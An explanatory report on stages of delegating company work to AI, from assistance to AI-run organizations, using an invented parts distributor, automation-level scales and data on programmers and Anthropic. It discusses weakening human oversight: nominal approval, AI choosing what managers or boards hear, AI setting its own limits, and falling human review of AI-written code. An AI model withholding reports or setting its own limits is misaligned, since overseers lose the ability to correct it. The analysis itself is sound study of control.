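# Stages of delegation from AI tools to AI-run organizations

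## The steps from AI assistance to an AI-run organization

Delegation means giving a task or a decision to someone else while keeping the right to take it back. In a company, the owners delegate to a board of directors, the board to a chief executive, the chief executive to managers, and the managers to staff. Companies can also delegate to artificial intelligence (AI) in steps, with AI first helping the staff, then replacing workers, then middle managers, then executives. The end state is an AI-run organization, in which AI systems make the operating and strategic decisions whether or not people still hold the titles. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the risks of AI, argues that companies' incentives to replace people could slowly cause humanity to lose control of its civilization, even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power.

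### What an organization delegates, and to whom

A task is a single piece of work, such as counting the boxes on a shelf. A role is the set of tasks that one person is responsible for. A decision right is the authority to decide something for the company, such as how much stock to buy. Companies often hand over a task but keep the decision right.

An organization can delegate a task in different ways. Under Taylorism, a doctrine of standardized work and central control, the manager prescribes the procedure. Under management by delegation, the manager sets a goal, some limits and the quality required, and the worker chooses the method. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) presents AI as a way to manage machines by delegation, giving them whole tasks instead of step-by-step instructions. As with people, this works only if whoever receives the task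 has some autonomy, enough skill, and feedback on the results.

An invented company buys car parts from manufacturers and sells them to garages. It employs 300 people: five executives, 27 middle managers and 268 frontline staff. One morning its stock of a common brake pad falls to 800 sets. The company sells 40 sets a day and the supplier needs 15 days to deliver, so it will sell 600 sets before new ones arrive. The other 200 are a reserve against a late truck or a busy week. Somebody now has to decide whether to reorder and how many sets to buy.

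Frontline staff do the work that directly makes the product or serves the customer, including office work such as coding or claims handling. At the distributor, a frontline stock planner notices the figure and proposes an order of 1,200 sets. The purchasing manager approves the order or sends it back. She is a middle manager, which means she reports to another manager and passes information, targets and decisions between the executives and the frontline. Executives set the organization's goals and allocate its money and people. The head of operations, an executive, set the limit on how much cash the company ties up in stock, but she doesn't review individual orders for brake pads. The board of directors, which ranks above everyone else, hires, pays and dismisses the top executives and approves the largest decisions, such as buying a competitor.

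Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided a decision into initiation (making the proposal), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring how the people responsible performed, and rewarding them accordingly). They called initiation and implementation together "decision management", and ratification and monitoring together "decision control". They argued that organizations whose decision-makers do not bear the financial consequences of their decisions survive by giving management and control to different people.

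Their explanation is that the knowledge needed for decisions is spread among employees and hard to pass on. The planner knows that a chain of garages has just opened an account, and the purchasing manager knows that the supplier delivered late twice this spring. The company therefore lets the people with the knowledge make proposals, and has somebody else approve them to guard against errors and self-interest. In a three-person parts shop, the owner knows everything relevant and does both the proposing and the approving. Fama and Jensen expect this in small firms, where the person who decides is usually also the one who loses the money.

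### AI agents in late 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many actions, using tools such as email, code or a bank account. The strongest agents now complete long technical jobs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models helped its engineers finish software migrations that were otherwise infeasible, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and in 30 hours put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous result in number theory, into a form that a computer can check. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures such ability by time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent should complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are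 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Agents' judgment lags behind their technical ability. METR staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI models useful, although within a year the best models had moved from clearly below METR's bar on that task to borderline above it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

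The difference between checkable work and judgment matters to the distributor. If an agent orders too few brake pads, everyone will see the empty shelf within weeks, but years may pass before anyone knows whether its recommendation of a new supplier was good.

### One order of brake pads through the four steps

The table follows the reorder from the company's current practice to the end state. It separates noticing the problem from proposing an action because software can take over the first without the second. Fama and Jensen did not make this distinction.

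| Step | Who notices the low stock | Who proposes the order | Who approves it | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Stock planner | Stock planner | Purchasing manager | Head of operations, in a monthly report |
| 1. Assistance to staff | AI system, and the planner who reads its alert | Stock planner, from an AI draft | Purchasing manager | Head of operations, in a monthly report |
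| 2. Replacement of workers | AI agent | AI agent | Purchasing manager | Head of operations, in a monthly report |
| 3. Replacement of middle managers | AI agent | AI agent | A second AI agent, within limits that the executives set | Head of operations, if the order breaks a limit |
| 4. Replacement of executives (end state: an AI-run organization) | AI agent | AI agent | AI agent, within limits that AI also set | The board, in a summary that AI wrote, or nobody |

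Assistance changes work the least of any stage. The planner still reads the alert, corrects the draft and sends it on under her own name. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) calls this stage augmentation and says that people keep control over the sequence of the work, the judgment and the accountability.

Retail reached this point well before AI agents existed. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, a 2010 study, examined a supermarket chain whose software advised store managers on what to order. Across 19,417 combinations of item and store, the managers consistently modified the advice. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested how such changes affect profit at a retailer of replacement car parts, a business very close to the invented distributor. The retailer let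 its merchants overrule the ordering software. The overrides cut profitability by 5.77%, though the merchants did better than the software at some stages of a product's life cycle.

That is one retailer, with software much simpler than a present-day agent. The result still gives an executive a reason to stop staff from overruling the software, but it also shows that merchants sometimes know things the software does not, and she would lose the use of that knowledge. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an article on the experiment, suggests letting the buyers choose which products to stock and the algorithm decide how much of each goes to which store.

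In the second step, an agent takes over the planner's role. It watches the stock, weighs recent sales against the supplier's delivery record, writes the order and, after approval, places it. The purchasing manager still makes the decision, but she used to question a colleague who could tell her about the new chain of garages. Now she reviews a system's proposals, possibly for thousands of parts, and has to find out for herself what it has missed.

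In the third step, AI replaces the manager. A second agent compares each order with the stock budget, and AI also does the rest of her job, such as setting targets and deciding which warehouse gets the last pads in a shortage. Automating only part of a manager's job is easy to mistake for this step. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) examined managers' and workers' views of AI "clones" of managers, with designs ranging from help with communication to systems that reallocate resources or authorize work with no person involved. A clone that only drafts the manager's messages is still assistance to staff, even though the person it assists is a manager.

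Removing levels of management is called delayering. It tends to widen the span of control, the number of people or agents who report to one manager. If the distributor dismissed its 27 middle managers without replacing them, each of the five executives would have about 54 direct reports instead of five or six. The step is therefore complete only when AI coordinates people as well as approving orders. Having one agent propose decisions and another ratify them may not provide the separation that Fama and Jensen thought essential, because two agents built on the same model may well share a blind spot, in which case the second would approve the first's mistakes.

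In the fourth step, AI decides how much cash to tie up in stock, whether to launch an own-brand brake pad, and whether to close a warehouse. The reorder now runs within limits that no person chose. A chief executive may still sign the accounts, and the board may still meet. The arrangement remains delegation in the sense defined above as long as they can take the decisions back, but that may be difficult in practice when no managers are left who know how the company works.

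Few firms will go through these stages in order. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* notes that an organization can be in several stages at once. The distributor, for example, could let AI approve every purchase while its sales desk uses a chatbot to polish emails. Engineers also have finer scales, known as levels of automation, for grading a single function such as purchasing.

### Work done, people remaining, decisions held

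News that a company "runs on AI" can mean that AI does most of the work, that few people still work there, or that AI makes the decisions. A firm can change a lot in one of these ways and only a little in another.

*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) estimates how much of the world's work people could delegate to AI agents. Two language models rated 18,796 task descriptions from an American database of occupations by how much of each task a publicly available AI agent could do in October 2026, and the results were then weighted by employment in 146 countries. On this measure, 35.2% of the world's working time goes to tasks that people could delegate at least in part, and only 2.5% to tasks they could delegate entirely. A blind human rating of 300 of the tasks agreed closely with the models' ratings, which eases the concern about using language models to judge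 what language models can do. The figures describe what is technically feasible, not what employers actually do or what the law allows.

Even in the 2.5%, people still make decisions, because full delegation in this index means that a person assigns the task and accepts the result. One obstacle the index records is accountability, meaning that a law, a license or liability requires a human to perform the task or sign for it. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño point out that a model can halve the time a radiologist spends on a report and still not be allowed to sign it.

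Handing work to a capable AI system does not automatically reduce an organization's headcount. If an agent takes over reordering at a parts distributor, the company can dismiss its planners, send them to visit suppliers, or keep them and sell more parts. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) models replacement as an organization's choice, based on comparing costs after allowing for risk. In this model, two equally capable AI systems can lead to different staffing because one is less reliable or exposes the firm to more regulation.

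The third quantity, who decides, can shift toward AI either less or more than the other two. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a San Francisco startup whose network of AI agents runs three small digital businesses. AI does the daily work, but a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. The opposite could happen at the distributor. If AI set every order quantity, price, delivery route and work schedule while drivers still drove and warehouse staff still lifted boxes, the company would keep nearly all its employees but hand over most of its decisions. A count of jobs lost would not show this change.

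### Order, speed and the loss of direction

The four steps are numbered from the bottom of the organization chart upward, but companies may not take them in that order. AI might replace middle managers before the people they supervise. Banerjee and Singh's model yields flatter hierarchies and identifies conditions under which middle managers are especially vulnerable, but it assumes that the cost of AI rises no faster with ability than the cost of human skill does. Founders of a new firm could also start with AI in every position.

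How fast companies will move is just as uncertain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, predicts that competition will lead people to hand over control to AI through a series of small, apparently sensible decisions. Each decision would save time or money, and a firm that held back would fall behind its rivals. This argument is based on incentives and needs testing against how firms behave. A distributor that saves a little on stock does not put its competitors out of business within a month, and a badly supervised agent can cost more than it saves.

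Human direction becomes nominal when people keep formal authority, the recognized right to decide, but almost never change what the AI decides. They no longer have real authority, the effective control over what happens. This can happen before the fourth step. The purchasing manager in the second step approves every order, but if she has approved the last 2,000 without a change, no one could tell from the approval log whether the agent is very good or she has stopped reading.

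## Scales for measuring how much is delegated to a machine

Engineers used scales to describe levels of automation long before companies had AI agents. These scales run from a person doing everything to a machine acting without telling anyone. The best-known has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which is about remotely controlled undersea vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms.

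Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, but nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do varied underwater jobs alone. Sheridan and Verplank therefore looked for arrangements in between. One was supervisory control, in which a person gives the machine a task and then monitors it. The ten levels are ways for a person and a computer to share one decision. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reprints the shortened list that most engineers use. It appears here with the distributor's brake-pad order as an example.

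| Level | What the computer does | The brake-pad order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The planner works out the order herself |
| 2 | Offers all the options | It lists every supplier and pack size |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists three possible orders |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It proposes 1,200 sets |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It sends the order once the purchasing manager agrees |
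| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the order at 5 p.m. unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the order and emails her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It sends the order and keeps a record that she can look up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It sends the order and mentions it if it judges the matter worth her time |
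| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It orders what it likes and takes no instructions |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person doesn't respond. At level 5 the order waits for the purchasing manager's approval, so if she is ill for a week the shelves may run empty. At level 6 the order goes out unless she stops it, so if she is away for a week every mistaken order goes through. How long she has to stop an order therefore matters a lot. The shortened list mentions only a restricted time, but in Sheridan and Verplank's original the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". Five minutes in the middle of the night would meet the shortened version's requirement but not the original's.

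From level 7 upward, the manager can correct an order only after the agent has sent it, and the levels differ in what she finds out. At level 8 she can look up any order, but she has to think to ask. At level 9 the agent decides what to tell her, so if she gets no report, she can't tell whether nothing happened or the agent considered what happened unimportant.

The original table ran to three pages. Separate columns listed the person's functions, such as requesting options and approving an action, and the computer's, such as fetching options and starting the action, with arrows between them. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Johnson and colleagues complain that engineers have since applied the levels to whole systems of people and machines, and they quote Sheridan as being surprised that readers took the levels so seriously.

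### Four functions, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the scale by splitting automation into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. They meant the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

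For the brake pads, acquiring information means reading the stock count and the supplier's delivery record. Analyzing it means predicting that 600 sets will sell before new ones arrive. A person or a machine then decides to buy 1,200 sets and sends the order. A warehouse full of barcode scanners may have completely automated the first function, acquiring information, while leaving the third, deciding what to buy, entirely to people.

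The next table applies the four functions to the steps from assistance to an AI-run organization. The numbers in the "choosing" column are Sheridan and Verplank's levels.

| Step | Acquiring information | Analyzing it | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Low: the planner checks the stock | Low: the planner estimates sales | 1 | Low: the planner sends the order |
| 1. Assistance to staff | High: AI watches the stock and raises an alert | Medium: AI forecasts sales and the planner checks | 4: AI drafts one order | Low: the planner sends the order |
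| 2. Replacement of workers | High | High: AI weighs sales against the supplier's record | 5: the purchasing manager approves | High: AI sends the order |
| 3. Replacement of middle managers | High | High | 8, within limits that the executives set | High |
| 4. Replacement of executives | High | High | 9 if AI decides what the board hears, 10 if the board has no say at all | High |

In the first step, much of the change is in gathering and analyzing information, which a single number for the decision would not show. Between the second and third steps, only the "choosing" column changes, although the company has replaced a whole layer of managers. The fourth step hardly shows up, because none of the four functions covers who sets the limits on an order.

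### Scales made for AI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), proposed six levels of autonomy, defined by the AI's role. At level 0 people use no AI. At level 1 AI is a tool for routine subtasks, such as checking grammar. At level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work, such as summarizing a set of documents, when a person asks. At level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while people give guidance or do subtasks. At level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent.

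The same paper grades ability separately, by comparing AI with skilled adults. An "expert" system, for example, performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of those adults. Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but Morris and colleagues stress that the best level for a task may be lower than the highest one available. For example, driving instructors will still want cars that can't drive themselves, even when self-driving cars can go everywhere.

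Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defined their levels by the user's role instead. They illustrated all five with one agent, one set of tools and one request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy:

- **Operator (level 1).** The user plans the research, and the agent helps with searches, summaries and code.
- **Collaborator (level 2).** They divide the work, and the user can edit the agent's part or take it over at any time.
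- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent plans and does the work. The user answers its questions and can ask for changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
- **Approver (level 4).** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants a signature for an important action.
- **Observer (level 5).** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

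Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is, since the agent's abilities are the same in every version. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision.

They also propose a test. Evaluators first run the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, they add approvals, then feedback, then closer collaboration, until it reaches that rate. The least help it needs to do so determines its level. That amount depends heavily on the agent's ability, which fits awkwardly with the idea that autonomy is a design choice. A company would also want to know how much supervision its agents actually get.

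Feng and colleagues define a user as any person or AI that makes the initial request, which is the most important detail for a study of organizations. At the distributor, the ordering agent's user could be the purchasing manager in the second step and another AI agent in the third. The ordering agent could be at level 4 in both steps, even though no person approves anything in the third.

OpenAI's scale comes closest to naming an AI-run organization. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists its five levels as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations, the last meaning AI that can do the work of an organization. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI showed the scale to employees on July 9, 2024, and placed itself at the first level at the time, close to the second. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where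 AGI, the company's stated goal, was supposed to fall on this list.

This scale measures ability. A system at the fifth level could do all the distributor's work, but the distributor might still use it only to draft emails. The next table shows the three AI scales side by side, but the same number on different scales does not mean the same amount of delegation.

| Level | Morris and colleagues: role of the AI | Feng and colleagues: role of the user | OpenAI: what the AI can do |
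|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | (no such level) | (no such level) |
| 1 | Tool | Operator | Hold a conversation |
| 2 | Consultant | Collaborator | Solve problems at a human level |
| 3 | Collaborator | Consultant | Take actions |
| 4 | Expert | Approver | Help with invention |
| 5 | Agent | Observer | Do the work of an organization |

The word "consultant" can be confusing because Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that waits for a person to call on it, while Feng and colleagues use it for the person when the AI leads the work.

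*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks agents by how little the user has to contribute and how little of the code the developers write. The scales published in 2026 mostly simplify or reuse earlier ones. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) has three levels: tool, partner and autonomous agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of agents that companies build for their own use, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the existing scales. All of these scales grade an agent or a way of working with one, so a company with hundreds of agents would get a separate grade for each.

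### Why one number cannot describe a firm

Suppose the distributor has gone partway toward automation. The grid shows where some of its decisions might fall on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

| Department | 1: a person decides alone | 2–4: AI suggests | 5: AI acts if a person approves | 6: AI acts unless a person vetoes | 7–10: AI acts, then reports or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Yearly supply contracts | Comparing new suppliers | Large orders | Substitutes for missing parts | Routine reorders |
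| Warehouse | Closing a site | Weekly staffing plan | Overtime | Moving stock between sites | Picking routes |
| Sales | Terms for a large chain | Draft quotes | Big discounts | Offers to lapsed customers | Replies about delivery times |
| Finance | Bank loans | Cash forecasts | Payments to suppliers | Credit limits for small garages | Matching invoices to deliveries |
| Personnel | Dismissals | Shortlists of applicants | Job advertisements | Shift swaps | Answers about vacation days |

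Every department has decisions at both ends of the scale. If a company reduced the grid to one figure, that figure would depend on what it counted. Suppose that in one month the AI purchasing agent places 1,000 routine orders worth $2 million in total, the purchasing manager approves 20 large orders worth $1 million, and the head of operations signs a supply contract worth $6 million. AI acting alone would have made 98% of the month's purchasing decisions but committed 22% of the money.

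The cells can also change from day to day. Some engineers design systems that adjust their own level while running, an approach known as adjustable autonomy. A purchasing agent might normally act at level 8 and drop to level 5 when the stock figures look wrong. An annual survey of the company would record whichever level its staff had in mind when they answered.

### The case against levels

Some researchers think the idea of levels is a mistake. Johnson and colleagues argue that numbering the levels implies that each one gives the machine more power than the last, and that this is often false. At level 3, the computer narrows the options to a few and the person picks one. If she has no other way to learn the options, the computer may influence the result more than its low level implies. At the distributor, a manager who picks from three suppliers that AI chose out of 40 may have less say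 than one at level 5 who can reject any order and look up the alternatives.

They also point out that any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. The robot cars in the Urban Challenge, a race organized by the American defense research agency DARPA, had to find their own way around a set course, but they could not have gone to buy groceries. Similarly, whether an AI "runs purchasing autonomously" depends on whether purchasing includes tasks like negotiating with a supplier after a fire destroys its factory.

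Johnson and colleagues' deepest objection is that people and machines depend on each other, so a designer cannot move a task from one to the other without affecting the rest of the work. At the distributor, the planner used to phone the supplier about orders and would hear about strikes and price rises. Once an agent sends the orders, nobody makes those calls, and the company loses a source of information that was in nobody's job description. Johnson and colleagues would have designers work out what each party needs from the other, including help that isn't strictly necessary, such as a warning that a job is running late.

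*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) also criticizes the idea of levels of autonomy. It followed a 2012 report on military autonomy, also critical of levels, by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. According to a University of Colorado page, the myths include the beliefs that autonomy has clearly separated levels, that more autonomous machines simply substitute for people, and that full autonomy is always desirable.

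Defenders of levels can reply that much of this criticism addresses careless use. Sheridan and Verplank wrote about a single decision, and they expected that as computers took over some human functions, the demands on the remaining functions would grow. The newer scales explicitly reject the idea that a higher level is always better. Feng and colleagues, for example, write that more autonomy does not simply make a better agent. Splitting automation into four functions also answers part of the complaint, though Johnson and colleagues reply that it still ignores how the functions depend on each other.

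Levels of automation also have practical uses in design, regulation and research. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the American aviation regulator, lists them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites the standard levels of driving automation as proof that such scales can support regulation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several ways of dividing a simulated control task between an operator and a computer, on the theory that intermediate levels keep the operator involved and aware of what is going on.

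Evidence from real workplaces gives the defenders less support. In an exchange with fellow researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often differ from what observers see there. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to predict how a company will perform at "level 6", but it matters less for someone who only wants to record who has to approve a brake-pad order.

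### What the scales leave out of a firm

A pilot who switches on the autopilot already knows the destination, works with a crew that someone else hired, and doesn't pay for the fuel. Scales designed for such settings can leave out who sets goals, hires staff, and controls spending, which matter a great deal in a company.

A scale of delegation can leave out who sets the goals. Suppose an AI agent orders brake pads for a distributor. If the executives raise the reserve from 200 sets to 600, the agent will buy more, and it will buy the same amount if another AI raises the reserve instead. The agent's level of delegation is the same in both cases, but in the second, no person decided to tie up the extra cash.

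The scales also leave out who hires and supervises whom. In Sheridan and Verplank's original table, only the person could request options and only the computer could report back, so the person was always in charge. In a company, AI can also direct people, for instance by assigning routes to drivers. Suppose an AI purchasing agent also conducts the purchasing manager's annual review and sets her bonus. The agent stays at level 5 because she still has to approve its purchase orders, even though it is now her boss.

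Control of money also needs a separate measure. An agent that can spend $500 a day without asking anyone is at a higher level than one that needs approval for each payment from the company's main account, but a mistake by the second could cost far more. Feng and colleagues' distinction between autonomy and agency applies here, because access to a bank account is a tool. They also argue that an agent that needs only a simple approval to start generating revenue is about as risky as one that needs none.

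Finally, a level describes a single decision and doesn't include how many decisions a person oversees. If the purchasing manager spends all of her 160 working hours a month reviewing orders, she has almost ten minutes for each of 1,000 orders, enough to phone the supplier about the doubtful ones. With 10,000 orders, she has less than a minute for each, but the agent is still at level 5.

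## How assistance turns into replacing workers

A job can survive the automation of many of its tasks. Economists usually study automation with the task model. They divide work into separate tasks and consider, for each one, whether a machine would replace the person or make her more productive. The job disappears only if no remaining task needs a person, or if the company can regroup the remaining tasks into fewer jobs.

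Suppose the parts distributor has ten stock planners, and AI takes over watching stock levels and writing routine orders, which take up 40% of their time. All ten still have work, such as chasing late deliveries, but only enough for six full-time jobs. If the company had only one planner, the same software would free two days of her week but not eliminate her job, unless a colleague could take over the other three days of work.

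### The cost of checking

The task model leaves out the order in which people do their tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) argues that this order helps determine which tasks a company gives to AI. It describes production as a sequence of steps, each done in one of three ways. In a manual step, a person works without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the result. In an automated step, AI passes its result straight to another AI step without a person checking it. A chain is a run of AI steps with a single check at the end.

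Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents it. AI could fetch the data, analyze it and draft the report in one go, so she would check only the draft. In the model, checking the draft takes the same time whether AI did one of the earlier steps or all of them, so each step added to the chain saves her a check.

The drawback is that AI has to get every step right. If it succeeds 90% of the time at each of three independent steps, the whole chain succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of the time. A person checks each attempt and sends the work back until it is right, so the expected human time is the time for one check divided by the chain's probability of success.

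A chain also saves hand-offs. An earlier draft by the same economists, *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (2025), explains that companies divide work among people because a specialist needs fewer skills than someone who can do everything, and so costs less per hour. But companies lose time whenever one worker passes unfinished work to the next.

Suppose, with invented figures, that three people at the distributor prepare each order before the purchasing manager sees it. An analyst forecasts sales in 20 minutes, the planner writes the order in 10, and a clerk books the delivery in 15. Each of the two hand-offs takes 5 minutes. An AI agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and a person needs 12 minutes to check its work, whether it has done one step or all three.

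| Minutes of human time per order | By hand | AI, with a check after every step | AI chain, with one check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting sales | 20 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Writing the order | 10 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Booking the delivery | 15 | 13.3 | 16.5 |
| Two hand-offs | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 55 | 50 | 16.5 |

With a check after every step, AI saves only five minutes. Once checking time is included, the planner writes the order faster than the AI does. If the company chose the faster method for each step separately, she would keep writing orders and the total would be 46.7 minutes. The chain takes 16.5 minutes, so the company hands her step to the AI too, although she is better at it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which AI gets the middle step right only 30% of the time and a three-step chain still costs less than half as much as assigning each step to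 a person or AI, whichever costs less.

At 1,000 orders a month, the manual method takes 917 hours, or nearly six full-time jobs at 160 hours each. The chain takes 274 hours, or fewer than two full-time jobs. The company now needs someone who can judge a finished order, and may not need an analyst or a clerk for this work.

The result depends heavily on the check being quick. If the checker had to go through all three steps, at 12 minutes each, the chain would take 49 minutes and the company would do better to keep the steps separate. The calculation also assumes that she catches every mistake. An order based on a bad forecast can look normal, and if she approves it, the company ends up with unsold brake pads.

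Reliability matters just as much. If AI got each step right only 60% of the time, the chain would take almost 56 minutes, slightly more than doing everything by hand. At 70% it would take 35 minutes, and at 80% about 23. Demirer, Horton and colleagues conclude that better AI may change little until it passes some threshold, and then lead a company to reorganize a whole stretch of work at once. AI has been getting more reliable on longer tasks. In March 2024, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

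The order of steps in a workflow can affect whether a company uses AI. In another of the economists' examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The company uses no AI if the good and bad steps alternate, but uses it for both good steps if they are next to each other.

Data on actual use fit this pattern. Demirer, Horton and colleagues combined a list of occupational tasks with human ratings of what AI could do and Anthropic's data on what people used it for. They took the order of the steps from business processes documented by practitioners and, for a wider range of occupations, from a language model. The steps that AI did came in unbroken runs more often than chance would produce. When similar steps in different workflows were compared, AI was more likely to do the ones where it also did the steps on either side, which suggests that the runs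 don't arise only because neighboring steps resemble each other. This is a reason for caution about estimates that add up delegable tasks without considering where they fall in a workflow, such as the 35.2% of working time in *The Delegation Divide*.

### How far Anthropic has gone

Anthropic is an unusually advanced case because it builds the AI it uses and has reshaped much of its work around it. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, the company reported that its Claude models now wrote about nine-tenths of its code (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the amended filing, gives the share as more than 90% of code contributions in September. Each engineer also contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

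These figures show who writes the code but little about who decides what to build. An engineer who contributes 45 times as much code is probably not 45 times as useful, because lines of code are easy to produce and some do very little.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs. The company estimates that Claude led under 1% of its own AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work that counted as led by Claude.

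Software can record who wrote a line of code, but deciding who led a research project takes judgment. Here that judgment came from a model built by the company whose progress it was rating. If the model overstates AI's role, the 26% is too high. The growth since February would be less distorted, provided that the rating method stayed the same.

A narrower test supports the same conclusion. Choosing what to do next is a large part of a research leader's job, and Anthropic compared Claude's choices with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

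Checking has become the scarce resource at Anthropic, as one would expect from the chain model. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees instead spend time building tools that show what the agents are doing, and hiring managers put more weight on judgment and less on technical expertise. Anthropic also told investors, according to Europa Press, that it does not expect to be able to let Claude safely build successive generations of advanced models without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

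### Two studies of programmers

Outside the AI companies, the change is easiest to measure in programming, because programmers leave a record of almost everything they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, as measured by merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that the company has accepted.

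The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after she started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that influenced everybody, such as pressure from the boss, but not the effect of a developer becoming more ambitious in the same month she started using AI.

Developers' average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute only part of this to AI. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%, with a modest jump at first and further growth as the developer used the tools more. Two other methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though the researchers argue that those methods understate an effect that grows with use. The gain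 was much larger in newer parts of the code than in older ones. The company put no limit on AI spending, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

By the end, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, but it had not cut its programming workforce proportionally. Total output rose to 3.1 times its starting level while output per active developer roughly doubled, so about 50% more people were contributing code than at the start. Some of them may have been managers, who made the largest gains and had often written little code before.

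The largest change was in who checked the work. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also wrote less when they did review, and the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure would not detect code that works today and that nobody will understand in two years.

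Public code shows a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that develop AI and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with signs of AI use than of those without, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it.

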